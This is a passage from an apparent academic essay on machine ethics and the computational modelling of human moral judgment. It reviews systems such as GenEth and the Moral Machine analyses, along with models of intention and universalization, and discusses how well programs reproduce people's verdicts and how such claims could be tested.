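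Anderson and colleagues say that a weighted sum cannot express how these duties are related, and two of the training cases prove this for the scale they use. Let *h*, *b* and *r* be the weights for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Accepting scores higher in the antibiotic case only if 3*r* > 4*h* + 4*b*. Trying again scores higher in the chemotherapy case only if 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*r*, which doubles to 4*h* + 4*b* > 4*r*. Together these require 3*r* > 4*r*, which is impossible if *r* is positive.

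The proof depends on the scale, though, because whether the duties can be added up depends partly on how someone chose to number them. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 points higher on autonomy than trying again, instead of 3, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce all 18 verdicts.

### GenEth and its examiners

GenEth, which the Andersons developed between 2012 and 2014, infers duties from cases instead of starting from a fixed list. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that an ethicist enters one case at a time, naming the features that matter, the degree to which each is present and which act is better. The program then infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the better act and a duty to minimise any feature present in the worse act. Its principle for comparing acts initially treats them all as equally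 good, and the program narrows the principle only as far as the cases require.

When the ethicist enters two cases with identical features and opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then withdraw a verdict, name a feature that separates the cases, or score an existing feature on a wider scale. This is a small mechanical version of reflective equilibrium in which the ethicist still makes the moral judgments.

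In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The features are avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The ethicist supplied six cases. The car should not interfere when the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object or speeds to get a passenger to hospital. It should take over when the driver speeds for no apparent reason or fails to brake for a person in the road.

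From the six cases GenEth produced a principle with five clauses. One act is preferable to another if any of these is true:

- It does better at staying in lane.
- It does better at avoiding collisions.
- It does better at preventing harm to people.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit and is at most one point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

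The principle fits all six cases but can go badly wrong on a seventh. Suppose that a driver swerves out of her lane to miss a child, and the car could steer her back. The first clause favours taking control because that does better at staying in lane, but the third favours leaving her alone because that does better at preventing harm, so the principle ranks each act above the other. Anderson and Anderson warn that six cases cannot cover everything and that further cases would refine the principle. Adding this case would force GenEth to narrow the first clause, but someone would first have to think of it.

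To test GenEth, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about four areas: reminders to take medicine, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They call this an "Ethical Turing Test", although, unlike in a standard Turing test, nobody had to guess which answers came from a machine. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four matched on 95 of 112 answers (85%), and the lowest individual rate was 75%. On every question, most of the ethicists gave the same answer as the program.

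About 60% of the questions were training cases, where the program was bound to repeat what it had learned. So the overall score is better evidence that other ethicists share the trainers' judgments than that the learned principles work on new cases. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx covers. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine partly because they expected more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics.

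Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues object in their survey of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), that a decision not to act is also a moral decision, and that keeping machines out of disputed areas gives up the good they might do there. Self-driving cars, for example, could prevent many accidents. The objection is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to compare the risks of keeping these cars off the road until ethicists agree with the risks of letting them act on one faction's view.

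The Andersons also put a learned principle into a small humanoid robot, Nao, that reminded people to take their medicine. An overseer entered the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefit of taking it. Over time, the robot updated how far each possible act satisfied or violated its duties, and it chose the act that the principle ranked highest. The Andersons believe this was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. It acted on its moral judgments rather than only reporting them, but it relied on the overseer to work out the possible harms and benefits beforehand.

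### Networks that sort killings

Unlike GenEth, which produces a principle that people can read, Guarini's neural networks end up with a large set of numbers. Guarini trained them to classify short descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die, including the motive and the consequences, as acceptable or unacceptable. According to the notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, the networks could then classify a separate set of test cases. They had learned how combinations of act, motive and outcome tend to affect the verdict.

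Guarini also wanted to know how a machine might revise its verdicts. According to Zhong and colleagues, a second network, the Metanet, compared pairs of similar cases to which the first network had given opposite verdicts, and flagged the features that made the difference. For instance, if the first network accepted a woman killing a man to save bystanders but rejected a woman killing a man in revenge, the Metanet would flag the motive.

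Guarini concluded that a network can classify cases without exceptionless moral principles, but that reclassifying them requires "contributory" ones. A contributory principle specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act, but leaves the verdict open. "Revenge counts against a killing" is an example, since other features might outweigh revenge. Revision would need such principles because anyone who changes a verdict based on the motive is treating motive as a reason, and will have to ask whether it is also a reason in other cases.

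The result only partly supports particularism, because a contributory principle with a fixed direction conflicts with Dancy's view that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Guarini's evidence is also limited, because a network's verdicts can follow a rule that nobody programmed into it. A small network with a few inputs may behave exactly like a short rule that nobody has yet written down.

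### The lifeboat

Howard and Muntean built on Guarini's approach. Their model is a function with four kinds of input:

moral label = *M*(facts, action, consequences, intentions)

The label is right, wrong or neutral. Their test cases come from the "lifeboat" of the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1974 compared rich countries to a boat with too few places for everyone in the water. Take a boat with four seats, two people aboard and three people swimming beside it. A trainer could label three of the possible acts as follows:

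| Act | People aboard afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Admit two | 2 + 2 = 4 | Right |
| Admit three | 2 + 3 = 5, too many for the boat | Neutral, by convention |
| Force one out | 2 − 1 = 1 | Wrong |

If a boat has two empty seats and three people are in the water, admitting two leaves one person behind, but no act could seat everyone. Forcing someone out of the boat while it still has two empty seats loses a life needlessly. Admitting all three is impossible, and Howard and Muntean treat such cases separately because they leave the agent with no options to choose from.

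"Neutral" normally describes a possible act that is neither right nor wrong, such as sitting on the left side of the boat, but this convention also applies it to acts that nobody can perform. A network can classify those impossible acts correctly by learning that the people aboard must not outnumber the seats, which requires addition but no moral sense. Accuracy on a test set with many impossible cases is therefore partly a measure of arithmetic.

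The network also receives intentions as numbers. The notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition* mention flags for bribery and for wanting to save a particular person to get the passengers' possessions. With these, a network can learn to give different labels to a captain who admits two swimmers because there is room and a captain who admits the two who paid. A person enters the fact that the captain took a bribe; the program does not infer it from his conduct. Howard and Muntean say that these intentions are only data and correspond to nothing inside the artificial agent. This matters for the claim that a machine could *implement* moral decision making, since Ana's own intention is one of the states that keep her on the kerb.

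During training, each network first learns to match the trainer's labels, and an evolutionary algorithm then keeps the better networks and produces variations on them. The designer can make the search favour simple or fast networks as well as accurate ones. Howard and Muntean also consider extending the model with NEAT, a method that evolves a network's wiring along with the strengths of its connections. They compare this process to the way a person acquires a virtue, which they think resembles practising a skill.

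The best networks in the lifeboat experiment all gave the wrong answer on one example, case 14. Howard and Muntean then changed its label. If the old label had been a mistake, the networks might seem to have revealed an inconsistency in their trainers' moral judgments, and a machine that could do this reliably would be very useful.

One relabelled case is weak evidence that networks can identify wrong labels. A network may disagree with a label because the label is wrong, because the case is an exception, because the inputs leave out the feature that matters, or because the training set has too few similar cases. Agreement among the best networks adds little evidence, since they learned from the same labels and the search selected them by the same standard. Once the trainers change a label to match the networks' answer, the networks' accuracy goes up whether or not the new label is better.

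A mismatch between a network's output and the trainers' label can be misleading as evidence that the label is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that trainers mislabelled 10 of 200 cases, and that the networks' outputs differ from 8 of those 10 labels and from 19 of the 190 correct ones. Only 8 of the 27 mismatches, or about 30%, are then labelling mistakes. A proper experiment would plant wrong labels at random, without telling the people who review the mismatches, and count how many planted labels and how many correct labels differed from the networks' outputs.

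A network's error can still be a useful prompt to re-examine a case's label. If Howard and Muntean looked at case 14 again and found a moral reason to change the label, that reason justifies the change. GenEth handles this more cleanly because it defines a contradiction exactly, as the same features with opposite verdicts. A network's error indicates only that a case does not fit the pattern the network has found in the others.

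### Other machines, and how people have tested them

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the references, and selected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They included only work that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and gave enough detail to build from. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each paper by its ethical theory. After several rounds of discussion, they could not agree on four, which they labelled "Ambiguous".

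The newer survey by Zhong and colleagues sorts systems into top-down designs that apply a theory or a set of rules, bottom-up designs that learn from examples, and hybrids such as MedEthEx. Most top-down systems use formal logic, but others use scores. One home robot, for example, rates each act from −5 to 5 on each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics and adds up the ratings. Its designers give the example of the robot deciding whether to fill an order for food that may be bad for the person who wants it.

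The bottom-up systems are more varied. Truth-Teller, from 1994, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons they share, but leaves the verdict to the user. Noothigattu and colleagues modelled the preferences of individual people who had answered dilemmas about self-driving cars, then combined the models into a kind of vote. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out acts and receives rewards or penalties, so the designer's moral views enter through the rewards. Delphi, a language model from 2021, was trained on a large collection of people's moral judgments and answers questions in ordinary English about everyday situations. Critics found that rewording a question could change its answer.

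Testing has lagged behind design. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, nearly half of the papers on top-down systems report no evaluation, though some of these work through an example instead. Papers on bottom-up systems usually include a test, since a set of labelled examples can serve as one. The field has no standard measure, and researchers often invent both the scenarios and the criteria for success, so readers can seldom tell whether one system is better than another.

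The physical experiments are small. Alan Winfield and colleagues used wheeled robots a few centimetres across. One played a human wandering towards a virtual hole, and the ethical robot had to get in its way. A harder version had two "humans" to save. Louise Dennis and colleagues later checked a reconstruction of the robot's decision procedure with software that examines every possible run of a program. They proved, among other things, that the robot chooses an act it predicts will let the human fall only if it predicts a fall for every other act. This is a far stronger guarantee than a few successful trials could give, but it covers only the choice among predicted outcomes, so the human can still fall in if the robot predicts wrongly.

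Zhong and colleagues find few complete logic-based systems that work in realistic situations, which they attribute to the work of encoding every relevant fact by hand. Jeremy, MedEthEx and the lifeboat model are limited in the same way, because a person must first turn each situation into numbers.

### Language models

Large language models do not need this preparation. Ana could describe the man on the kerb in her own words and ask what to do, and the model would have to pick out his dizziness, the promise and the time from her description. This answers much of Klein's objection about the choice of variables.

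Language models acquire their moral behaviour in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, including novels, advice columns, court judgments and arguments about right and wrong. It picks up how people talk about moral questions, but also how they lie, threaten and make excuses. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or other models score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

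Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents about how their models should behave, and use such guidance in training. This method is a hybrid on a very large scale, because people write the principles from the top down but the model learns to follow them from examples and scores. Unlike GenEth's clauses, which show what the program learned, the written principles show only what the developer wanted, and a model can depart from them in cases that its training did not cover.

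## How closely do programs reproduce human moral judgments?

To test how well a program simulates human moral judgments, researchers have to compare its answers with people's. Many psychological theories are too loose to test this way. Awad and colleagues point out that researchers usually state these theories in words and predict only that people will choose an act more often in one kind of case than in another. A program has to give a definite answer for every case, so researchers can count its errors.

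### A grammar for trolley cases

The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgment to grammar. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks they judge acts in much the same way.

Mikhail's (2017) main evidence, in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, is a pair of trolley cases. In the first, a bystander can throw a switch to divert a runaway train from five men towards one. In the second, someone on a footbridge can stop the train by throwing a man in front of it. Either action kills one man and saves five. The 40 people whose answers he presents mostly judged the first action permissible and the second wrong. The difference was very large (a chi-squared statistic of 29.0). If 20 people judged each case, that corresponds to roughly 19 approving the first action and 2 approving the second. The participants struggled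 to explain their judgments, and one wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) explains the pattern by two legal rules that people know without being aware of it. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which can permit a harm that is a side effect of achieving a greater good, but not a harm that is the means to it. A program could apply this analysis as follows:

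1. List the events that the act causes, in order of time.
2. Find the good outcome that the agent is aiming at.
3. Count every event that helps to bring it about as a means, and every other event as a side effect.
4. If there is a battery among the means, return "impermissible".
5. Otherwise, return "permissible" if the good outweighs the harm.

In the footbridge case, the agent seizes the man and makes the train hit him, which stops the train. In the switch case, turning the train is enough to save the five, and the train hits the other man only afterwards. The program therefore returns the verdicts that most people gave.

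This account neatly explains two puzzling cases, but Mikhail designed it with such cases in mind, so the two verdicts are only weak support for it. Someone also has to draw up the list of events. Mikhail holds that the moral grammar is innate and common to all humans, which the answers of 40 people can't establish. In *Universal moral grammar* he claims only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty. A more immediate limitation for simulation is that the program returns only "permissible" or "impermissible", while groups of people are often split.

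### Inferring what someone intended

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that predicts how many people will approve of an action. The model starts from a diagram of the agent's choices, their effects and how much the agent values each effect, and it finds the plan with the highest expected value. It then tests whether the agent intended an effect by deleting that effect from the diagram and finding the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the model counts that effect as intended.

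Suppose Hank throws the switch to save five people. He intends to save them, because he would have no reason to throw it if they were not there. The death of the man on the side track is a side effect, because Hank would throw the switch even if the man were not there. But if the side track loops back to the main one, only the man's body can stop the trolley, so Hank's plan depends on the trolley hitting the man. According to the model, Hank then intends the man to be hit but not to die, which would explain why people approve less of throwing the switch in the loop case.

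An observer rarely knows what an agent values, so the model infers this from what the agent does. Suppose there is one person on the main track and five on the side track, and Hank throws the switch. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume a 10% prior chance that an agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Such an agent would certainly throw the switch here. If a decent agent would do so by mistake 5% of the time (a figure chosen for this illustration), the chance that Hank meant harm is

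(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69

The model then combines two scores. If *p* is the chance that he meant harm and *d* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, they are

intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *p*)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*d*))

The predicted share of people who find the act permissible is 0.8 times the intention score plus 0.2 times the lives score.

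| Effect of the switch | *p* | Intention score | Lives score | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves five, kills one | 0 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 87% |
| Saves one, kills five | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 10% |

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online. The stories had one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track, in 11 combinations. After reading that Hank had thrown the switch, participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to spare those on the main track. They also rated how far he believed that all lives count equally. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

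That is a very close fit, but the model had five free parameters, and four more constants set the shape of the two curves. A version with only three free parameters still reached 0.95, so the fit doesn't depend on having all five. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't report testing the model on track layouts they had held back. The result is therefore better evidence that the model can describe these 11 cases than that it can predict judgments about new ones.

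People also may not reason in this order, from intention to verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he did *not* help it intentionally. The deletion test gives the same result in both cases, because the chairman would have gone ahead regardless. A defender could distinguish doing something intentionally from intending it, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do, but that would not explain why harm and help get different answers. Plausibly, people sometimes judge the act first, and that verdict influences what they say about intention. If so, the model could match people's verdicts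 while following a different procedure, which would be enough for simulation but not for implementation.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Some acts seem wrong even though they harm nobody. For example, many people think they ought to vote, although one missed vote almost never changes an election. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people judge such acts by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Becoming a dentist passes this test even though society would collapse if everyone did it, because everyone already feels free to become a dentist and few people want to.

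Their main example is a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches far more fish than the old ones. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He has talked to all the others and knows that none of them will use it, so he would do no damage.

The model needs to know how many people *n* would use the hook if they felt free to, and how well things would go for the group if they all did, which is *U*(*n*). The probability that someone judges John's act acceptable is

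*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β))

Here τ sets how much the imagined consequences matter, and β sets how readily people approve when nothing is at stake. Let *U* be 0 when the lake is healthy and −1 when the fish are gone, and take τ = 1.39 and β = −1.15.

- If nobody else is interested, the lake stays healthy, so *U*(0) − *U*(*n*) = 0 and *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.15)) = 76%.
- If all 19 others are interested, the lake would collapse, so *U*(0) − *U*(*n*) = 1 and *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(0.24)) = 44%.

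Levine and colleagues found these percentages among about 600 people, who each judged one version or the other. But the values of τ and β above were picked to produce them, and two adjustable numbers can reproduce any two percentages. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because rival theories predict it incorrectly. The table includes a second experiment, with 250 people, in which everyone wanted to use the hook but the others kept to traditional fishing on principle.

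| Case | Judging by actual outcomes | Judging by what others seem to think wrong | Universalizing | Found acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else wants the hook | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | 76% |
| All the others want it but abstain | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong | 44% |
| All want it; lake collapses above five users | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong | 51% |
| All want it; no number of users harms the lake | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable | 93% |

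Levine and colleagues also tested whose welfare people consider. In this version, John owns a tour boat and wants to use a new engine oil. If too many people used it, the fish would die, which would ruin the fishermen but not harm John. Approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen wanted the oil too. This counts against one Kantian version of the idea, on which an act is wrong if universalizing it would defeat the agent's own purpose.

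In the most demanding test of the formula, 350 people each judged John's act six times, with the number of interested people ranging from 0 to 19. The fish died out at seven users for one group and at 13 for the other. Approval fell fastest around the point where the lake would come to harm. The same values of τ and β fitted both groups well, so the difference between the two curves came from the lakes rather than from adjusting τ and β for each group. The fit improved when Levine and colleagues replaced their idealised *U* with estimates from a separate group of participants. The Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters, fell from 621 to 609.

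However, they fitted the formula only to the 27% of participants whose answers changed with the number of interested people. Another 55% always approved, and 18% always disapproved. Some of the 18% may have doubted the story, since 14.6% of the people in the separate group thought that even one user would leave the fishermen worse off. The formula simulates the judgments of the 27% well in one kind of case, and Levine and colleagues do not claim that everyone universalizes or that universalizing is the main way people judge.

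The evidence from children is weaker still. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In one version of the story nobody else wants a stone, and in the other everybody does. When only the first story each child heard is counted, more children approved if nobody else wanted a stone. But of the 180 who heard both stories, 143 gave the same answer to each. Among the rest, 26 switched in the direction universalization predicts and 11 the other way.

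It is also unclear how people imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If everyone felt free to jump a queue, everyone would be planning around what everyone else would do. *How do People Universalize?* simulates such queues and compares people's judgments with those of models that vary in how thoroughly they plan and how deeply they reason about other people.

### Using a network to improve a theory

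Levine and colleagues began with a theory and designed cases to test it. With enough data, researchers can also look for patterns that no theory predicted. The largest such dataset comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. The game gathered roughly 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. It used 20 kinds of character, including babies, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats.

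Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their readable model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It then subtracts a penalty if the car must swerve to save that side, and another if the people on it are crossing illegally. If the totals are *L* and *R*, the chance that a player saves the left side is

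1 / (1 + e^(−(*L* − *R*)))

For example, a lead of one point for the left side gives it a 73% chance.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same decisions, giving it a full description of each dilemma but no theory of how people choose. The network did worse than the readable model on small samples but better on large ones, which showed that the readable model was missing some predictable pattern in the decisions.

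In a large enough data set, a model's biggest errors are a poor guide to what it is missing, because they are mostly noise. The average squared error against the data is the sum of the model's real error and the noise in people's answers. The readable model's worst error was on a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 players who saw it chose to kill the people, while only 11% to 26% did in 44 very similar dilemmas. The odd result was almost certainly a fluke or a fault, and revising the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

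Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the readable model with the network instead of with the raw data. The method, which they call scientific regret minimization, has five steps:

1. Train a flexible network on a very large set of decisions.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same decisions.
3. List the cases where the two make the most different predictions.
4. Look for something that these cases have in common, and add it to the readable model.
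5. Repeat until the readable model predicts about as well as the network.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths give an example of the third and fourth steps in an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*. In one dilemma, a car will hit a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally unless it swerves and hits a cat that is crossing legally. 78% of players saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the readable model predicted only 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Many of the worst cases set a person against an animal, and others set someone old against someone younger, so in the first round Agrawal and colleagues added rules in favour of people and of the young. In a later round they added an exception for criminals, whom players did not favour over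 animals as strongly.

| Predictor | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two penalties alone | 63.0% |
| The characters' values alone | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Readable model after four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Table of the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

No predictor could get near 100%, because different players gave different answers to the same dilemma, so the gain from 75.6% to 76.8% is larger than it looks. Even a table of the majority's choice in each dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the final model covers (76.8 − 50) / (80.4 − 50), or 88%, of the distance from guessing to the table. The true share may be higher, because Agrawal and colleagues scored the table on the same answers they used to build it, which made it automatically right on any dilemma that only one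 player had seen.

The researchers then ran three new experiments, with their predictions fixed in advance. In the first, participants choosing between saving a person and saving a dog from the car saved criminals less often than other people in all 18 comparisons. The second tested whether people blame children less for crossing illegally when no adult is with them, as players had seemed to do. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. In the third, all eight predictions held. When there was no crossing signal, people treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but gave a woman or an athlete more of the benefit of the doubt. These results support the method more strongly than the 1.2 points of accuracy do, because the patterns it found also appeared in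 new people.

The model predicts only choices in a game with no real victims, from descriptions that already list everything relevant. It also applies one set of values to players everywhere, since neither the model nor the network used a player's country as an input. The 80.4% limit applies only to predictors that use the dilemma and no information about the player. A predictor that also used the player's earlier answers might do better.

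### Language models and the average person

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported a very high correlation between a language model's moral ratings and people's average ratings. The models of that time are now long out of date, but the result suggested that a program trained to predict text had also learned a good approximation of common moral opinion.

Later comparisons found systematic differences. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that the models they tested had a stronger bias towards inaction than people do, and that the models' answers depended on how the question was worded. People's bias towards inaction, called omission bias, leads them to judge harm from an act more severely than the same harm from a failure to act. For example, some parents are reluctant to vaccinate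 a child even when the disease is more dangerous than the vaccine.

A bias towards inaction is easy to confuse with a bias towards answering "no". Suppose a model chooses inaction 80% of the time when asked "Should she throw the switch?", where inaction means answering "no", but only 40% of the time when asked "Should she leave the switch alone?", where it means answering "yes". If the two biases simply add up, the average of the two figures is 60%, which is 10 points above an even split, so the bias towards inaction is 10 points. The bias towards "no" is half the difference between the figures, or 20 points. A researcher who used only the first question would have put the bias towards inaction at 30 points, three times its actual size.

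*OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias that doesn't depend on how the question is framed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the tendency to answer yes or no into four parts: stance, position, word and verdict. These distinctions matter because a "no" could come from disapproval of the act, the order of the options or a habit of producing that word, and only disapproval is a moral judgment.

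A model can be sensitive to wording and still simulate people well, because wording affects people too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise would save nobody. Participants preferred the certain option by three to one. When the same options were described in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-in-three chance of 600), the preference was almost exactly reversed. A faithful simulation should reverse its preference too, even though a model that gave the same answer both times might be reasoning better.

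Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction isn't necessarily a mistake. An accurate simulation would favor inaction only as strongly as people do, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that the model favored it more strongly.

It also matters which people a model is supposed to match. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to several language models in different languages, to test whether a model's choices depend on the language and whether they reflect the attitudes of its speakers. Each model had its own pattern of moral preferences. These models, which included Llama 3, are now old, but the finding illustrates a general difficulty. If models differ on the same dilemmas, at most one can exactly match any given population. A developer who reports that a model agrees with people therefore has to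 specify which people, such as Brazilians, Japanese or the users of one American survey site.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a constant difference between them does not affect it. If people rate the wrongness of three acts as 1, 2 and 3 and a program rates them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the program rates each act as far more wrong than people do.

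Easy cases can also inflate it. Imagine 14 acts on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good). Everybody, including the program, gives five atrocities −4 and five kindnesses 4. The other four acts are controversial. People give two of them 1 and two of them −1 on average, and the program gives each one the opposite rating. The correlation over all 14 is

(160 − 4) / (160 + 4) = 0.95

The program misjudged every controversial act, and those are the only acts on which its judgment would be useful. Accuracy on Moral Machine dilemmas has the same weakness as a measure, because it depends on how many of the dilemmas are easy, such as a choice between saving a person and saving a cat.

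A program can predict people's average moral ratings very well and still be a mediocre simulation of any one person, because averaging hides the differences between people. Suppose that half the variation in each person's ratings comes from views that everyone shares, and half is peculiar to that person. A program that captured the shared half perfectly would have a correlation of 0.995 with the average ratings of 100 people, but of only 0.71 with the ratings of any one of them.

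The average judgment sometimes doesn't describe any individual participant. In the large fishing experiment, 55% of participants always approved, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers. If everyone in this last group had switched from approval to disapproval exactly at the point where the lake would collapse, average approval would have dropped from 82% to 55%. A smooth formula could match both averages by giving each participant a 55% chance of approving beyond that point, even though 55% of participants would have been certain to approve and the rest certain not to.

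Language models pose a further problem because the test cases may be in their training data. Philosophers and psychologists have published trolley problems, along with people's answers to them, for decades. A model trained on those answers can repeat them without being able to judge a new case. Dilemmas invented for an experiment may also enter the training data once the paper is published. For example, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised a track with a second side track in 2015, and the training data of any model trained on the research literature since then may include it. A fair test needs cases written after the model's training ended, and they should differ from the old ones in structure, not just in names and numbers.

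Finally, a model may be the wrong kind to capture how people decide. Many simulations, including the readable model of the Moral Machine, give each option a score and favour the higher one. Awad and colleagues suggest a similar approach to kidney allocation, weighting patients' features by how much they matter to the public. But when Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about kidney allocation in 2025, they found forms of reasoning that simple preference models miss.

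Suppose, for example, that someone compares two patients by how many years each would gain from a transplant. If the difference is more than two years, she chooses the patient who would gain more. Otherwise she chooses the one with more children to look after.

| Patient | Years gained | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | 10 | 0 |
| Grace | 8.5 | 1 |
| Helen | 7 | 2 |

She prefers Grace to Farid, because the difference is only a year and a half and Grace has a child. For the same reason, she prefers Helen to Grace. But she prefers Farid to Helen, because Helen would gain three years less. To match all three choices, a scoring model would have to score Grace above Farid, Helen above Grace, and Farid above Helen, which is impossible. A program with her two-line rule would get all three right, but a scoring model will get at least one wrong, however much data it has.

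## What would count as a test of the hypothesis?

H1 requires only that some technique, perhaps one not yet invented, can simulate, implement or extend moral decision making, so no experiment can refute it. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued more generally in 1934 that no observation can refute a bare claim that something exists, because the thing may exist somewhere no one has looked.

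A proof of impossibility could refute H1, which observations can't do. But the proof about the railway engineer concerns getting every case right across an infinite class, which is more than H1 requires.

Repeated failure can still make H1 less credible. Imagine an observer who gives even odds that some technique can simulate the decisions of hospital triage officers to an agreed standard. If such a technique exists, she thinks each decade of serious work has a 30% chance of finding it. After three decades without success, her probability should be

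(0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5) = 0.26

Three decades of failure have roughly halved her confidence. The calculation works only because she specified in advance whose decisions count, which decisions count, and how close a match has to be, none of which H1 specifies.

A testable version of the hypothesis would specify a technique, a group of people, a class of decisions and a required accuracy. For example, it might predict that a language model reading the same notes as the triage officers of three named hospitals will match 85% of their decisions next year. A score of 70% would refute that prediction. If its defenders then lower the required accuracy, or drop or relabel the cases the model got wrong, they are making a new claim and need new data to test it.

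### Five kinds of evidence

Agreement with people is only one thing a researcher can check. The table shows five checks applied to a program meant to decide as Ana does.

| What the program should do | In Ana's case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Match people on familiar kinds of case | Predict her choice for another dizzy stranger | Accuracy well below what people's own consistency allows |
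| Match people on new kinds of case | Predict her choice when a burst pipe is flooding a neighbour's flat | A sharp drop in accuracy when the structure of the case changes |
| Change its answer when it should, and only then | Answer "go" if a paramedic is with the man, and ignore the colour of his coat | Answers that depend on the coat, or don't depend on the paramedic |
| Give reasons that affect its answers | Cite his being alone, and answer differently when he isn't | Cited reasons that make no difference |
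| Act as people act | Stay on the kerb, if it controls a robot | A robot that judges it should stay, and leaves |

A table of Ana's past choices would get every case it contains right but give no answer for the burst pipe. A language model might answer the pipe case well and still go wrong because of the coat. Conduct matters because H1 is about decisions rather than verdicts. The checks on changes and reasons are relevant to implementation because they test what happens between the input and the answer, though two quite different mechanisms could both pass them.

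### How accurate could a perfect simulation be?

People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect model of their views would mispredict some of their answers. The highest accuracy any predictor can reach is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose that Ana answers a set of yes-or-no moral questions on two different days, and that her two answers match 85% of the time. Assume that she has a stable view on every question, that each answer has the same chance *e* of departing from it, and that these slips are independent. Her answers match if neither is a slip or if both are:

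(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.85

*e* = (1 − √(2 × 0.85 − 1)) / 2 = 0.082

Each answer therefore has about an 8% chance of differing from her view, so no program can match more than about 92% of her answers. A program that predicted 90% of them would have captured nearly everything predictable in them. If a program scored 98% on a large set, we should suspect that it had already been given the answers.

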